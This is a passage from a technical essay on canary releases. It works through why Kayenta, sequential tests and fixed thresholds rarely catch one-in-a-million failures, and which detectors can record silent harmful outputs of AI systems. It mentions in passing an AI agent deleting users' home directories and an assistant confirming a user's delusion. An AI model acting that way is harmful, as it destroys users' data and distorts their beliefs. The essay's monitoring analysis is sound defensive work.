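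The number of failures within a minute doesn't affect this result. A canary that failed every request for 30 minutes and none in the other 30 would pass on this metric, because half of the pairwise differences would be zero. Other metrics would probably reveal such an outage, but a burst of silent data deletion might not change any other metric.

### Longer runs and wider points

A longer canary barely helps. Over a full day, which gives 1,440 one-minute points, the interval excludes zero only when at least 757 points (53%) contain a failure. The required share falls towards one half as the run gets longer, but never below it, because the estimate is a median. A version that produced a severe failure in 45% of minutes would therefore pass however long the canary ran.

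Changing the width of the points has a larger effect. The table applies the same formula to the running example's canary, judged once on the full day's data. The last column shows the failure rate at which the expected number of points with a failure equals the required number. At that rate, the chance of an alarm is roughly 50%.

| Width of each point | Points in a day | Requests per point | Points that must contain a failure | Failure rate needed |
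|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 8,640 | 12 | 4,409 (51%) | 1 in 17 |
| 1 minute | 1,440 | 69 | 757 (53%) | 1 in 94 |
| 5 minutes | 288 | 347 | 161 (56%) | 1 in 420 |
| 20 minutes | 72 | 1,389 | 45 (63%) | 1 in 1,400 |

A one-day canary that collects the recommended 50 points can use points about 20 minutes wide at most. Even with points that wide, the severe failure would have to be 700 times as common as it is to have a 50% chance of triggering an alarm.

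Graff said that Netflix was moving the other way, towards collecting data every five or ten seconds, so that a bad release would reach users for less time before the first verdict. This clearly helps with crashes and slowdowns, but it makes the judge less sensitive to rare errors, because each data point covers fewer requests and is more likely to be zero. Graff also said that the algorithm has trouble classifying sparse and spiky metrics, and counts of severe failures are extremely sparse.

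### How the outlier filter deletes failures

Outlier removal, if an operator turns it on, can discard the failures before the test begins. The filter measures the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the series, then sets limits three times that distance below the 25th and above the 75th. This is a widely used rule for spotting extreme values, but Kayenta extends the limits to the 1st and 99th percentiles wherever those lie further out. Spinnaker describes this change as a way to keep more data.

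A full day of one-minute failure counts might have ten minutes with a failure and 1,430 without. The 25th and 75th percentiles are then both zero, as is the distance between them, so both limits are zero. A 99th percentile above zero could still keep the ten values from being removed, but it is zero too, because ten minutes is less than 1% of the day (about 14 minutes). The filter therefore removes all ten values as outliers. This result is again calculated from the documented formula, and the exact cut-off depends on how the software interpolates percentiles.

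In the running example, a failure that affected one request in 10,000 would produce about ten such minutes during the canary. After full release, it would happen 1,000 times a day.

Those ten minutes would not have changed the verdict, since the test needs 757. But the filter also hides them from anyone reading Kayenta's report, which lists the minimum, maximum and mean of each series after removing outliers. An engineer checking the report for anything odd would see a maximum of zero. The filter suits metrics such as latency, where an extreme value is often a measurement error. In a count of severe failures, the outliers are the failures themselves, so the safe setting is the default, which keeps them.

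### Missing values and averaged scores

Default settings cause a different problem with error counters. Many counters produce no data until the first error occurs, so a healthy control may have an empty series. If the judge removes gaps, it has nothing to compare the canary with, so it labels the metric Nodata and leaves it out of the group's score. This happens when the old version never produces the failure, which is when a single failure in the canary is most informative. The metric would not count against the canary even if a severe failure occurred every minute.

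Removing gaps can also hide a change in frequency when both versions have errors. Suppose the control had one error in each of three minutes, the canary had one error in each of 30, and the remaining minutes are blank. Removing the blanks leaves three ones for the control and 30 ones for the canary. The judge compares the typical size of an error minute, so it detects no difference and passes the canary despite a tenfold increase in errors.

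The remedy is to set `nanStrategy` to `replace`, which turns the blanks into zeros. The `mustHaveData` option is wrong for this purpose because it fails any metric without data, including an error counter that is empty because no errors occurred. Kayenta also fails the canary outright if half or more of its metrics have no data. This protects against a broken monitoring system, but it isn't triggered by a single empty counter among ten metrics.

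Kayenta's scoring can then pass a canary even though the test has flagged a metric. If a canary has four equally weighted groups, and one of ten metrics in one group is High, that group scores 90 and the overall score is 97.5, which passes. If those ten metrics form the only group, the overall score is 90. Spinnaker's suggested threshold of 95 would reject that score in the final run, but an example configuration in Argo Rollouts' *Kayenta* sets the threshold at 90, and a score equal to the threshold passes.

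Kayenta can miss early trouble in a similar way. Under the suggested settings, each of the three hourly runs covers only its own hour, and the first two need only score at least 75, so a canary that scores 80, 80 and 95 succeeds. More runs also increase the chance that random noise ends a good release. Netflix later adopted sequential tests that address this problem.

Google's internal service rejects a release if any check fails, rather than averaging the results, but it can still miss a dangerous anomaly. Davidovič and Beyer explain that the service learns how each system typically behaves during a release and discounts expected check failures. If a team keeps retrying a release with a dangerous anomaly, the service eventually treats the anomaly as normal and stops flagging it.

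To get around averaging in Kayenta, operators can mark the metric critical, so that a High result sets the whole score to zero. They can also put the metric in its own group, if that group has enough weight. Leaving it out of every group does not work, because Kayenta evaluates ungrouped metrics but does not count them in the score.

A count that is usually zero also needs a different measure of effect size. The default ratio of means is undefined when either mean is zero, and the judge then skips the threshold and uses only the statistical test. For such metrics, Spinnaker recommends cles, the proportion of canary-baseline pairs in which the canary's value is higher. Because cles ranges from 0 to 1, an operator who switches to it but keeps an old threshold of 1.1 will never get a High result.

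These settings are worth using because together they prevent several ways of losing a real alarm, but none of them makes the test more sensitive. The effect-size threshold and the critical flag apply only after the interval has cleared the tolerance band, so the requirement of 38 minutes out of 60 remains. In one of Spinnaker's own examples, the control has no errors, the canary has some, gaps are replaced by zeros and the metric is marked critical. The canary fails with a score of zero, which under the documented rule requires errors in most of its minutes.

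### What Kayenta catches reliably

Kayenta is designed for changes that affect a large part of the traffic, and it works well for them. The workbook's version that fails 20% of requests would produce about 14 errors per minute in the running example's canary. The canary would then have more errors than the control in nearly every pair of minutes, and Kayenta would classify the metric as High after the first hour.

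Kayenta can also detect moderate slowdowns. Suppose average latency varies from minute to minute with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds. If the minute averages are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, Kayenta can detect a slowdown of about 4.5 milliseconds 95% of the time from an hour of data. A person comparing two jagged graphs could easily miss that, and would also have to repeat the comparison for every metric and every release. The fresh baseline removes differences unrelated to the new code, such as cold caches.

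The best-known estimate of the benefit comes from the navigation company Waze. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users. They do not explain how Waze arrived at this figure. The estimate also covers canary releases in general, not Kayenta specifically, and in the pipeline they describe, which Waze was still testing, a person confirmed Kayenta's result before each release. The figure is plausible, and preventing that many incidents would greatly benefit any operator, but it does not weight incidents by severity.

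Davidovich and Chamley recommend two checks before trusting a configuration. The first is an A/A test, which measures false alarms by comparing the old version with itself and should always pass. The second is to release a deliberately broken version, which should fail. This measures power, but only for faults as common as the planted one, so planting an obvious fault doesn't show whether the canary would catch a rare one. Graff's summary was that "Canaries aren't magic", describing them as a final check after testing that depends on the operator knowing which numbers indicate a healthy application.

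### Gandalf's measured results

*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) gives detection figures for a comparable system, the service that monitors updates to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Unlike Kayenta, it groups error messages into distinct types of fault and uses the previous 30 days to forecast how often each type should occur. It marks an anomaly when the count is more than four standard deviations from the forecast. To find an update that could be responsible, it counts each fault as a vote for the updates installed on the same machine before it and against those installed afterwards, and gives recent updates more weight. A classifier then uses measures such as the number of machines and customers affected to decide whether the damage is wide enough to stop the rollout.

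Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software that hosts customers' virtual machines. Li and colleagues report a precision of 92.4%, so about one alarm in 13 was false. They also report a recall of 100%, by which they mean that no bad update caused a high-impact outage. Of the suspicious updates, 99.2% were stopped before they reached the main production regions.

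The Gandalf paper reports 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall for updates to Azure's management services, across more than 1,200 regional deployments. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real problems. Recall normally means the share of real problems that a system catches, which from these counts would be 37 out of 39, or 94.9%. The published 99.8% looks like the share of all deployments that were not missed problems, 1,198 out of 1,200. Both figures are impressive for an automated system, but the lower one is the right comparison for a canary's power.

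Both figures also count only problems that somebody discovered, so a fault that harms one customer in a million and never becomes an incident does not lower recall. Of the two known misses, one happened because the logs were incomplete and the other because the faulty component reported generic timeouts instead of specific errors.

In a case closer to the subject, an update to an agent, a helper program on Azure's machines, accidentally deleted an important folder. Nothing failed until a customer's operating system update touched the missing folder and triggered faults, which Gandalf attributed to the operating system update. Li and colleagues also show a fault that emerged more than 32 hours after a deployment, when a one-day canary would already have ended. Gandalf's fast analysis covers one hour on either side of each deployment, so only its slower analysis, which covers 30 days, could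 find a fault like that.

People can also overrule a correct alarm. When Gandalf stopped one update in an early test region, the responsible team said from experience that the failures were unrelated, and the release manager asked to bypass the decision. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage, and a closer investigation confirmed that the update had caused the failures.

### Fixed thresholds

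The simplest alternative to a statistical comparison is a limit on a count. Argo Rollouts, a release tool for Kubernetes (a system for running software across many machines), works this way by default. In an example from its *Analysis & Progressive Delivery*, the tool measures the success rate every five minutes and counts a measurement below 95% as failed. After three failed measurements, it aborts the release and returns all traffic to the old version. Another example sets the limit at ten server errors.

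If an operator sets that limit to one and tolerates no failed measurements, a single recorded event stops the release. For a failure that the old version never produces, this is the rule assumed in the previous section's calculations. In the running example, it has a 9.5% chance of raising an alarm, compared with practically zero for Kayenta on the same data.

Argo's examples measure errors with irate, a function in the monitoring system Prometheus that calculates a per-second rate from the last two readings. An isolated error earlier in the five minutes doesn't affect that rate, so a one-event rule needs a query that counts all errors in the period. Hand-written limits can also contain mistakes. One of Argo's examples accepts any error rate up to 95%, apparently because the threshold was copied from the success rate, although the success-rate check beside it would still stop such a release.

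A fixed limit is a poor substitute for Kayenta on ordinary metrics. A 95% success threshold passes a version that fails 4% of requests, even if the old version failed almost none. A limit of one server error would reject nearly every release of a busy service, which always has a few errors. The one-event rule suits only events that should never happen, and only if some metric records them.

Kayenta could imitate the rule if the metric were a running total of failures instead of a count per minute. After the first failure, every later minute of the canary's series would be above zero while the control's stayed at zero. By the documented rule, one failure in the first 23 minutes of an hourly run would make the metric High in that run, and a later failure would make it High in the next run if the total carried over. But the points would no longer be independent, so the 98% confidence level would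 not be valid, and a fixed limit does the same thing more clearly. Argo Rollouts can also call Kayenta during a release, so an operator can use the statistical comparison for latency and ordinary errors and a limit of one for the few events that should never occur.

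## Comparing counts directly, once or continuously

Kayenta can miss a recorded failure because its judge compares per-minute values. An operator who has the individual failure events can instead compare the number from the canary with the number from the control. This makes much better use of a single failure, but it doesn't shorten the wait for one to occur.

### The canary's share of the failures

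Suppose the two groups together produced *K* failures, and the canary served a share *s* of all exposures. If the new version is no worse than the old one, each failure had probability *s* of occurring in the canary. The number of canary failures then follows a binomial distribution with *K* trials, each with probability *s*. The p-value is the probability of getting at least as many canary failures as the operator observed.

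Statisticians call this an exact conditional test. It is exact because it uses no bell-curve approximation, which would be inaccurate for a handful of events, and conditional because it treats the total *K* as fixed. The operator doesn't need to know the background rate, and a busy evening doesn't distort the result if it affects both groups equally.

In the running example, the canary has 1% of the traffic. If it produces one failure and the other 99% produces none, then *K* = 1 and the p-value is 0.01, so one event is enough to reject the release at the usual 5% level. With one canary failure and four control failures, the p-value is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, which is still low enough to reject. The power of this test over one day is the 9.5% chance that the canary contains at least one failure.

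The calculation can be wrong if failures come in clumps, for instance when a script retries a destructive command five times, so it is safer to count affected users than requests. Tracking more kinds of severe event also adds false alarms, just as tracking more metrics does.

### Full control or fresh baseline

The p-value of 0.01 depends on comparing the canary with all the remaining traffic. Against a fresh baseline of equal size, a single failure is equally likely to occur in either group, so the p-value is 0.5. If the baseline has no failures, four canary failures give a p-value of 1/16, or 0.063, and five give 1/32, or 0.031, so at least five are needed to get below 0.05.

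A canary needs about 9.2/*p* exposures to have a 95% chance of containing at least five failures, because the average number of failures must be 9.15. This is about three times the 3/*p* exposures it needs for a 95% chance of at least one. The table shows canary sizes between these two, for a failure that affects one request in a million and never occurs in the old version.

| Size of control relative to canary | Canary failures needed | p-value | Canary requests for 95% power | Time at 100,000 a day |
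|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 times (all other traffic) | 1 | 0.010 | 3.0 million | 30 days |
| 19 times | 1 | 0.050 | 3.0 million | 30 days |
| 4 times | 2 | 0.040 | 4.7 million | 47 days |
| 2 times | 3 | 0.037 | 6.3 million | 63 days |
| Equal | 5 | 0.031 | 9.2 million | 92 days |

In the one-day canary, the chance of five failures is about one in 13 million, so an operator who follows the standard advice to use an equal-sized fresh baseline and requires statistical significance has practically no chance of rejecting the release.

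Davidovich and Chamley recommend comparing the canary with a baseline that matches it in deployment time, number of instances, and type and amount of traffic. They warn that cache warm-up, heap size (the memory a program has claimed) and load balancing can all make a newly started canary differ from servers that have been running for days. Without a matched baseline, an operator could blame the new version for timeouts that any server produces in its first few minutes. Old servers with a slow memory leak may also crash more often than a canary with a new bug, which could hide the bug.

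For latency and ordinary errors, these effects are large and failures are plentiful, so the fresh baseline is the better choice. Server age seems unlikely to affect whether an AI agent deletes a home directory, so the larger control is much more useful for that kind of failure. An operator can use both in the same release, judging latency against the fresh baseline and severe events against all other traffic. If a severe event might depend on a recent restart, the operator can also compare the canary with the first days of earlier releases. A fresh baseline with four times the canary's traffic also helps, reducing the wait from 92 days to 47.

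The large control requires the operator to assign traffic at random. If the canary goes to volunteers or to one small region, its users may have more or fewer failures for reasons unrelated to the new version, and *s* is no longer the right probability.

### When the old version fails too

So far, the failure has been unique to the new version. Many severe events also have a background rate, and the question becomes whether the canary has too many of them. With the rest of the traffic as its control, an operator usually knows the background rate *p*₀ fairly precisely. To detect a rise to *p*₁, the canary needs about

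*n* = (*z*₁√*p*₀ + *z*₂√*p*₁)² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

exposures, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are set by the false alarm rate and the power. For 5% false alarms and 95% power, both are 1.645.

To detect a doubling from 1 to 2 failures in 100,000 requests, the formula gives a sample size of about 1.6 million canary requests, or 16 days in the running example. Over that period, the old version would produce about 16 failures on average and the new one about 31, and the operator should roll back if the canary produces 23 or more. An exact calculation with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives almost the same sample size. If the operator must estimate the background failure rate from a fresh baseline group of equal size, the requirement roughly doubles to 3 million requests in each group.

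Background failures reduce power most when the new fault adds few failures by comparison. In the following table, the fault always adds one failure per million requests.

| Background rate | Canary requests needed | Time at 100,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 million | 30 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.7 million | 57 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 16 million | 157 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 114 million | 3.1 years |
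| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 billion | 30 years |

When the background rate is much larger than the added rate, the required sample is proportional to the background rate and inversely proportional to the square of the added rate, so a fault that adds half as many events takes four times as long to detect. An operator can shorten this time considerably by defining the event narrowly, for example by counting the home directories an agent deletes, which should have almost no background, instead of all its file deletions, which have a very large one.

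### A vaccine with a rare side effect

Medical researchers have faced this problem with much more at stake. RotaShield was the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. It occasionally caused intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one segment folds into the next. In July 1999 the CDC, the US public health agency, reported in *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* that the trials before licensing had found five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 controls.

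The difference was not statistically significant. Vaccinated infants made up 68% of the total, so under the conditional test, five or more of the six cases would fall among them by chance 39% of the time. Even if all six had been vaccinated, the p-value would have been 0.10, so no division of six cases between those groups could have shown a harmful effect at the 5% level. This was partly because the control group was so small.

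The United States licensed the vaccine in August 1998, and doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by June 1999. By early July the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants, 12 of them with symptoms within a week of a dose. CDC calculated that chance alone would produce 14 to 16 cases in the week after vaccination, but doctors report only some cases to such a system, so the 12 reports did not rule out a raised risk. In a California health plan, the risk in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times as high as in unvaccinated infants, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 50.

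Although none of these findings was conclusive, the agency recommended postponing vaccination. More data were due within months, and the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause would do little harm. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. *Rotavirus Vaccines* gives a later estimate of one case in every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants. At that rate, the original trials would have contained only one or two extra cases on average. I think the agency's reasoning transfers well to software. When a canary produces one unexplained deletion, holding the release for a few days does little harm, and an operator shouldn't wait for a p-value below 0.05 before doing so.

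The next vaccines needed far larger trials. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the trial of Merck's RotaTeq, which gave half the infants the vaccine and half a placebo. Infants of that age have about 50 cases per 100,000 infant-years, so the planners expected only eight cases among 60,000 infants in the periods after vaccination. After each confirmed case, a monitoring board compared the split of cases between the groups with a boundary derived from the conditional test.

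The planners also used a longer period for the control group. They expected any harm to occur mostly in the first week after a dose, so one boundary compared vaccine cases from that week with placebo cases from the whole 42 days. Under the binomial formula, three vaccine cases with no placebo cases are then enough to stop the trial, compared with six if the periods were equal. In simulations, the complete design had an 85% to 91% chance of stopping early for a vaccine as harmful as RotaShield.

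*Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports six cases of intussusception within 42 days of a dose among 34,035 vaccinated infants, and five among 34,003 who received the placebo. That is good evidence against a risk as large as RotaShield's. But after licensing, *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* found about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants receiving a first dose (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.2). At that rate, the RotaTeq trial would have contained half an extra case on average.

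Pooling trials still left few cases to compare. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* combined 25 trials of several vaccines, with 200,594 participants, and counted 11 intussusception cases among vaccine recipients and nine among placebo recipients within 31 days.

### Why repeated checking causes false alarms

The RotaTeq board checked its boundary after every case, and a canary operator would like to do the same. But an ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate has that rate only if the operator runs it once, at a time chosen in advance. Each further check adds another chance of a false alarm from random variation. With five equally spaced checks, the overall false alarm rate is about 14%, and an operator who keeps checking forever will eventually get one.

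In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report that Netflix developers were repeatedly running Kayenta's tests during a canary to catch problems early, although the tests were designed to be run once. To measure how this affected false alarms, they simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions and tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. With a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the Mann-Whitney test, which Kayenta uses, raised a false alarm in 57 of the 100 comparisons. Another common test, Kolmogorov-Smirnov, did so in 64.

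Repeated checks inflate false alarms much less when events are rare. Merck's planners chose not to correct their safety boundaries for repeated checks, preferring to err towards stopping. In Heyse and colleagues' simulations, a harmless vaccine had only a 6% chance of ending the trial early. The evidence changed only when a new case arrived, and the planners expected about eight cases. Similarly, while a counter of severe failures stays at zero, an operator can check it every second without adding any false alarms.

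A sequential test controls the false alarm rate however many times the operator checks the results. It can be explained as a series of bets. The operator starts with one dollar and bets on each new observation, at odds that would be fair if the two versions were identical. If they are identical, no betting strategy can make money on average, and the chance of the balance ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20. This limit is called Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. The operator can therefore raise the alarm as soon as the balance reaches 20 dollars, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

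### Netflix's test on whole distributions

Lindon and colleagues wanted a test that could run continuously and also detect more than a change in the average. One of Netflix's main measures is play delay, the time between pressing play and the start of the video. A new version could leave the average unchanged while making a few users wait much longer, and Netflix's engineers consider that a serious fault. The test therefore compares the complete distributions:

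1. For each group, calculate the share of observations at or below every possible value, for example the share of plays that start within 500 milliseconds.
2. Draw a band around each of these curves, wide enough that the true curves stay inside their bands at all times with a probability of, say, 99%.
3. Raise the alarm as soon as the two bands fail to overlap at any value. If only increases matter, count only gaps in which the canary has more high values.
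4. Otherwise, stop and accept the release once the bands show that the curves differ by less than a tolerance τ everywhere.

For a single check after *n* observations, the band extends √(ln(2/α)/(2*n*)) above and below the curve, where α is the permitted error rate for that group. The continuous version replaces this with

0.85 × √((ln ln(e*n*) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / *n*)

The term ln ln(e*n*), which grows very slowly, allows for unlimited checks. With 100,000 observations and an overall error rate of 1% split between the two groups, the continuous band is about 1.75 times as wide as the one-time band, so an operator needs roughly three times as much data to get the same precision. However, the sequential test raised no false alarms in the 100 simulated comparisons.

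The fourth step ensures that a canary always ends. Without it, a test of two identical versions would usually run forever, because more data could always reveal a smaller difference. The step also lets developers calculate in advance the maximum number of observations they will need.

Netflix tried the method on real releases of its viewing application. In the first case study, a change in the application's behaviour increased play delay, and the p-value fell below 0.01 after about 65 seconds. By 100 seconds, the bands showed that the median delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In the second, a bug prevented videos from starting on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts from the canary after 11.08 seconds. Lindon and colleagues say the existing one-time tests would have taken 30 minutes or longer.

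This is a large improvement for faults that affect many users. A bad release that would have affected the canary's users for half an hour is removed within about a minute, and a harmless release is much less likely to trigger an alarm.

### Why the bands are too wide for rare failures

The same method is practically useless for a failure that affects one request in a million. To show that two curves agree to within a radius *r*, even with a single check, each group needs about

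*n* = 2 ln(4/α) / *r*²

observations. With α = 0.01 and *r* = 0.01, that is 120,000, slightly more than the running example's canary serves in a day. With *r* equal to one in a million, it is 1.2 × 10¹³. All 10 million of the service's daily requests would take almost 3,300 years to supply one group.

The required sample grows with 1/*p*² because the band has the same width everywhere, so it must allow for the random variation in a common outcome, such as whether a play is faster or slower than the median. In a sample of *n* requests, that variation is proportional to √*n*, whereas the fault produces *np* failures. The failures stand out only when *np* is well above √*n*, which requires *n* to be much larger than 1/*p*². A count of failures that should never happen has almost no random variation, so a multiple of 1/*p* requests is enough.

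After one day, the running example's canary and an equal-sized baseline would each have a continuous band of about ±0.96 percentage points at the 1% error rate. A failure would have to affect about 1.9% of canary requests, or 1,900 requests, to separate the two bands. Accepting the release under a tolerance of one or two percentage points therefore provides no information about a one-in-a-million fault.

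For errors, unlike for measurements such as play delay, Lindon and colleagues apply the test to the time gaps between successive events, which become shorter if the new version fails more often. This works when errors are frequent, but by the formula above, two groups with equal numbers of gaps need at least 34 each before the bands can separate at the 1% level, even if every canary gap is shorter than every control gap. If the old version never produces the failure, the control has no gaps, so its band covers every possibility and the test can never raise an alarm.

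They acknowledge a related difficulty with slow events. The method assumes that the distribution of gaps stays the same throughout the canary. This is reasonable for a test that lasts seconds but much less so for one that lasts days, because viewing habits change with the hour. For such cases they suggest a test that compares the groups' shares of the events instead.

### Sequential tests on counts

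Lindon and Malek (2020) developed that test in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*. It is a continuous form of the conditional test that uses only which group each new event comes from. If the model versions are equally reliable, the next failure comes from the canary with probability *s*, whatever the time of day, so the gambler in the earlier explanation can bet on the source of each failure.

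Against an equal-sized baseline, a correct bet of everything on the canary doubles the balance. Five canary failures in a row turn one dollar into 32, which passes the threshold of 20. That matches the five failures of the one-time test, but one failure in the baseline would leave this gambler with nothing. A more careful gambler spreads the money over all possible values of the canary's true share. If the spread is uniform and all *k* failures so far came from the canary, the balance is

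2ᵏ / (*k* + 1)

Seven failures give 16 and eight give 28.4, so the alarm triggers at the eighth. For 95% power, the canary then needs about 13.1/*p* exposures, which takes 131 days in the running example instead of 92. Requiring three more failures makes it possible to check continuously and still recover from an occasional failure in the baseline.

A larger control also helps here. If the canary has 1% of the traffic and produces the first failure in either group, the uniform gambler's balance jumps from 1 to 50, and the operator can roll back immediately. If the control has already had one failure, the balance reaches only 16.8, just short of the threshold. An operator who expects background failures should place the bets closer to the canary's share of traffic, which Lindon and Malek also suggest when departures from equality are likely to be small.

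In their case study, a bug affected about 60% of devices at a streaming company, and the test found it in less than a second. As in the second Netflix case, the evidence was a shortage of successful video starts, which are extremely common. The speed is strong evidence of how well the method handles abundant data, but very little evidence of how it would handle one deletion a month.

*Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (Lindon and Kallus, 2024) extends the approach to events such as crash reports and customer support calls. Its test also gives a running estimate of how many additional events the new version has caused, which helps in deciding how urgent a rollback is. With the tuning value from one of the paper's illustrations, the test is slightly slower than the uniform gambler, needing nine canary failures rather than eight against none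 in an equal-sized baseline. Lindon and Kallus report that a large streaming company uses the method to monitor all its active A/B tests.

They also derive how quickly the evidence grows in the long run, and background failures slow this growth. If only the canary fails, each failure doubles the evidence, but if the canary fails twice as often as an equal-sized baseline, doubling the evidence takes about 12 failures across the two groups.

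Sequential tests can still save time here. For the earlier doubling from 1 to 2 failures in 100,000, with a known background rate, the evidence growing at its long-run rate reaches 20 after about 780,000 canary requests, half the size of the one-time test. The real figure is somewhat higher because spreading the bets slows this growth, and an unlucky canary will take much longer. But larger increases trigger the alarm sooner, and the operator doesn't have to guess their size in advance.

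Some failures also arrive late, such as a memory leak that crashes a device hours after it starts running the new version. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) handles this by estimating how many devices would have crashed so far if every device in the test had received the new version. Lindon and Kallus applied the method to a real canary that divided devices equally between two versions, and detected an increase in out-of-memory crashes almost immediately. The method's guarantee against false alarms is approximate and relies on a large number of events, so it suits a widespread leak better than a few catastrophic failures.

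An operator who knows when the canary will end can use a test designed for a known end point. In *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, Schultzberg and Ankargren advise Spotify's experimenters to choose a test based on whether data arrive in batches or continuously, and whether they can estimate the maximum sample size. *YEAST* (2024), for example, compares the difference in counts with a constant boundary up to a chosen end point, but its error control is also approximate. Group sequential tests, often used in medicine, allow a fixed number of checks at planned sample sizes. Lindon and Malek point out that online traffic makes it hard to match these sample sizes to a daily schedule, and cite a proof that every group sequential test has a continuous counterpart that can stop sooner.

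For a failure that the old version never produces, the choice of control matters more than the choice among these methods. With the remaining 99% of traffic as the control, the conditional test rejects the release at the first failure. No sequential test can reject it sooner, because until then a faulty canary and a sound one have both produced zero failures.

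## Failures that raise no error and the detectors they need

A single failure can trigger the one-event rule or the conditional test, but only if it is recorded. A harmful answer from an AI system usually arrives at normal speed with a success code, so the operator needs a detector, which is anything that records a bad output as an event. Every detector misses some failures, and most also flag harmless outputs. Both errors increase the traffic a canary needs.

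Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends four basic measurements for any service with users: latency, traffic, errors and saturation (how close the service is to its capacity). Google counts a response that has a success code but the wrong content as an error. A load balancer can count most requests that fail outright, but only end-to-end tests can detect wrong content.

If a failure does not change a metric, a test on that metric raises an alarm equally often whether or not the new version has the failure. The test's power therefore equals its false alarm rate, however many requests the canary serves.

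*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Of the severe ones, 14.5% were silent failures, in which the model ran successfully but returned invalid output without an error. Most of these involved poor answers, even to simple prompts. In the rest, a content filter let harmful text through or blocked harmless text.

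People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. One reason is that engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. One monitor, for example, raises an alarm if more than 4% of calls fail within an hour, so it misses calls that succeed but return a harmful answer. The data are old by the standards of AI, and 45.9% of the services were still in development or preview, so monitoring has probably improved since.

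### The available detectors

The delays in this table are typical values and vary between services.

| Detector | What it records | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check | Outputs or actions that match a written pattern | Milliseconds | Harm that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Classifier | Outputs that a small trained model scores as harmful | Under a second | Harm unlike its training examples |
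| Model as grader | Outputs that a large model rates as harmful under written instructions | Seconds to hours | Harm outside the instructions or outside the conversation |
| User ratings | Satisfaction among the users who leave a rating | Minutes | Harm that users enjoy or do not notice |
| Written complaints | Harm that a user noticed and reported | Hours to weeks | Harm that users never recognise or report |
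| Human reading of a sample | Anything a reader recognises as harmful | Hours to days | Nearly all rare failures, because few outputs are in the sample |

Rule checks suit failures that someone can describe exactly. An operator who worries about agents deleting home directories can log every file command and compare it with a list of protected paths. Such a rule should have almost no false positives, so one match can justify a rollback. But somebody has to think of the failure first. If nobody does, *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) calls the gap incidental, because a known check would have caught the failure if anyone had installed it. It calls a gap structural if no available signal could have revealed the failure.

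Classifiers and graders can detect harm that has no fixed wording. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, all from one week in December 2025, for those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Confirming a delusion about a government plot is one example. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the severity of the rest. The most common severe problem, a distorted picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

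An error counter would have registered none of these. The comparison formula from the previous section implies that a canary using the grader's flags as its metric could detect a doubling of that rate after about 21,000 conversations.

The small model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and the larger model never rated the rest. On a four-level scale, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This standard is lenient for a release decision because it counts a severe case rated as moderate as agreement. In a related experiment, Sharma and colleagues found that their grader sometimes gave different verdicts on responses with no apparent difference.

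User ratings can be misleadingly positive. In a separate set of over 500,000 rated interactions, conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's suggestions against their own values, often because they already regretted it. Ratings can therefore capture harm that users have recognised by the time they rate, but many people recognise it later or never.

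Complaints also depend on the user noticing the failure, and they usually take longer. A user whose database has vanished will probably complain within the hour, but one who sent a hurtful message drafted by an assistant may regret it without ever telling the company. A complaint can help a canary only if it arrives before promotion and the operator can tell which version the user had.

### Reading a random sample

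People who read a random sample of outputs can notice harm that nobody anticipated and no user reported. However, reading a random 1% of the running example's canary reduces *n* from 100,000 to 1,000, and the chance of finding the one-in-a-million failure drops from 9.5% to 0.1%. If all 1,000 outputs are harmless, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, which would mean 30,000 failures a day at full traffic.

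At two minutes per output, this reading would take one person 33 hours, most of a working week. To have a 95% chance of finding the failure, staff would have to read three million outputs, which would take 100,000 hours.

The same sample is very useful for more common faults. A fault that affects 0.8% of answers appears in about eight of every 1,000 outputs, and reading 375 gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Readers can also concentrate on risky subjects. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. Targeted reading finds more of the expected harm per hour, but some random reading is still worthwhile because unexpected harm could occur anywhere.

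### The cost of false positives

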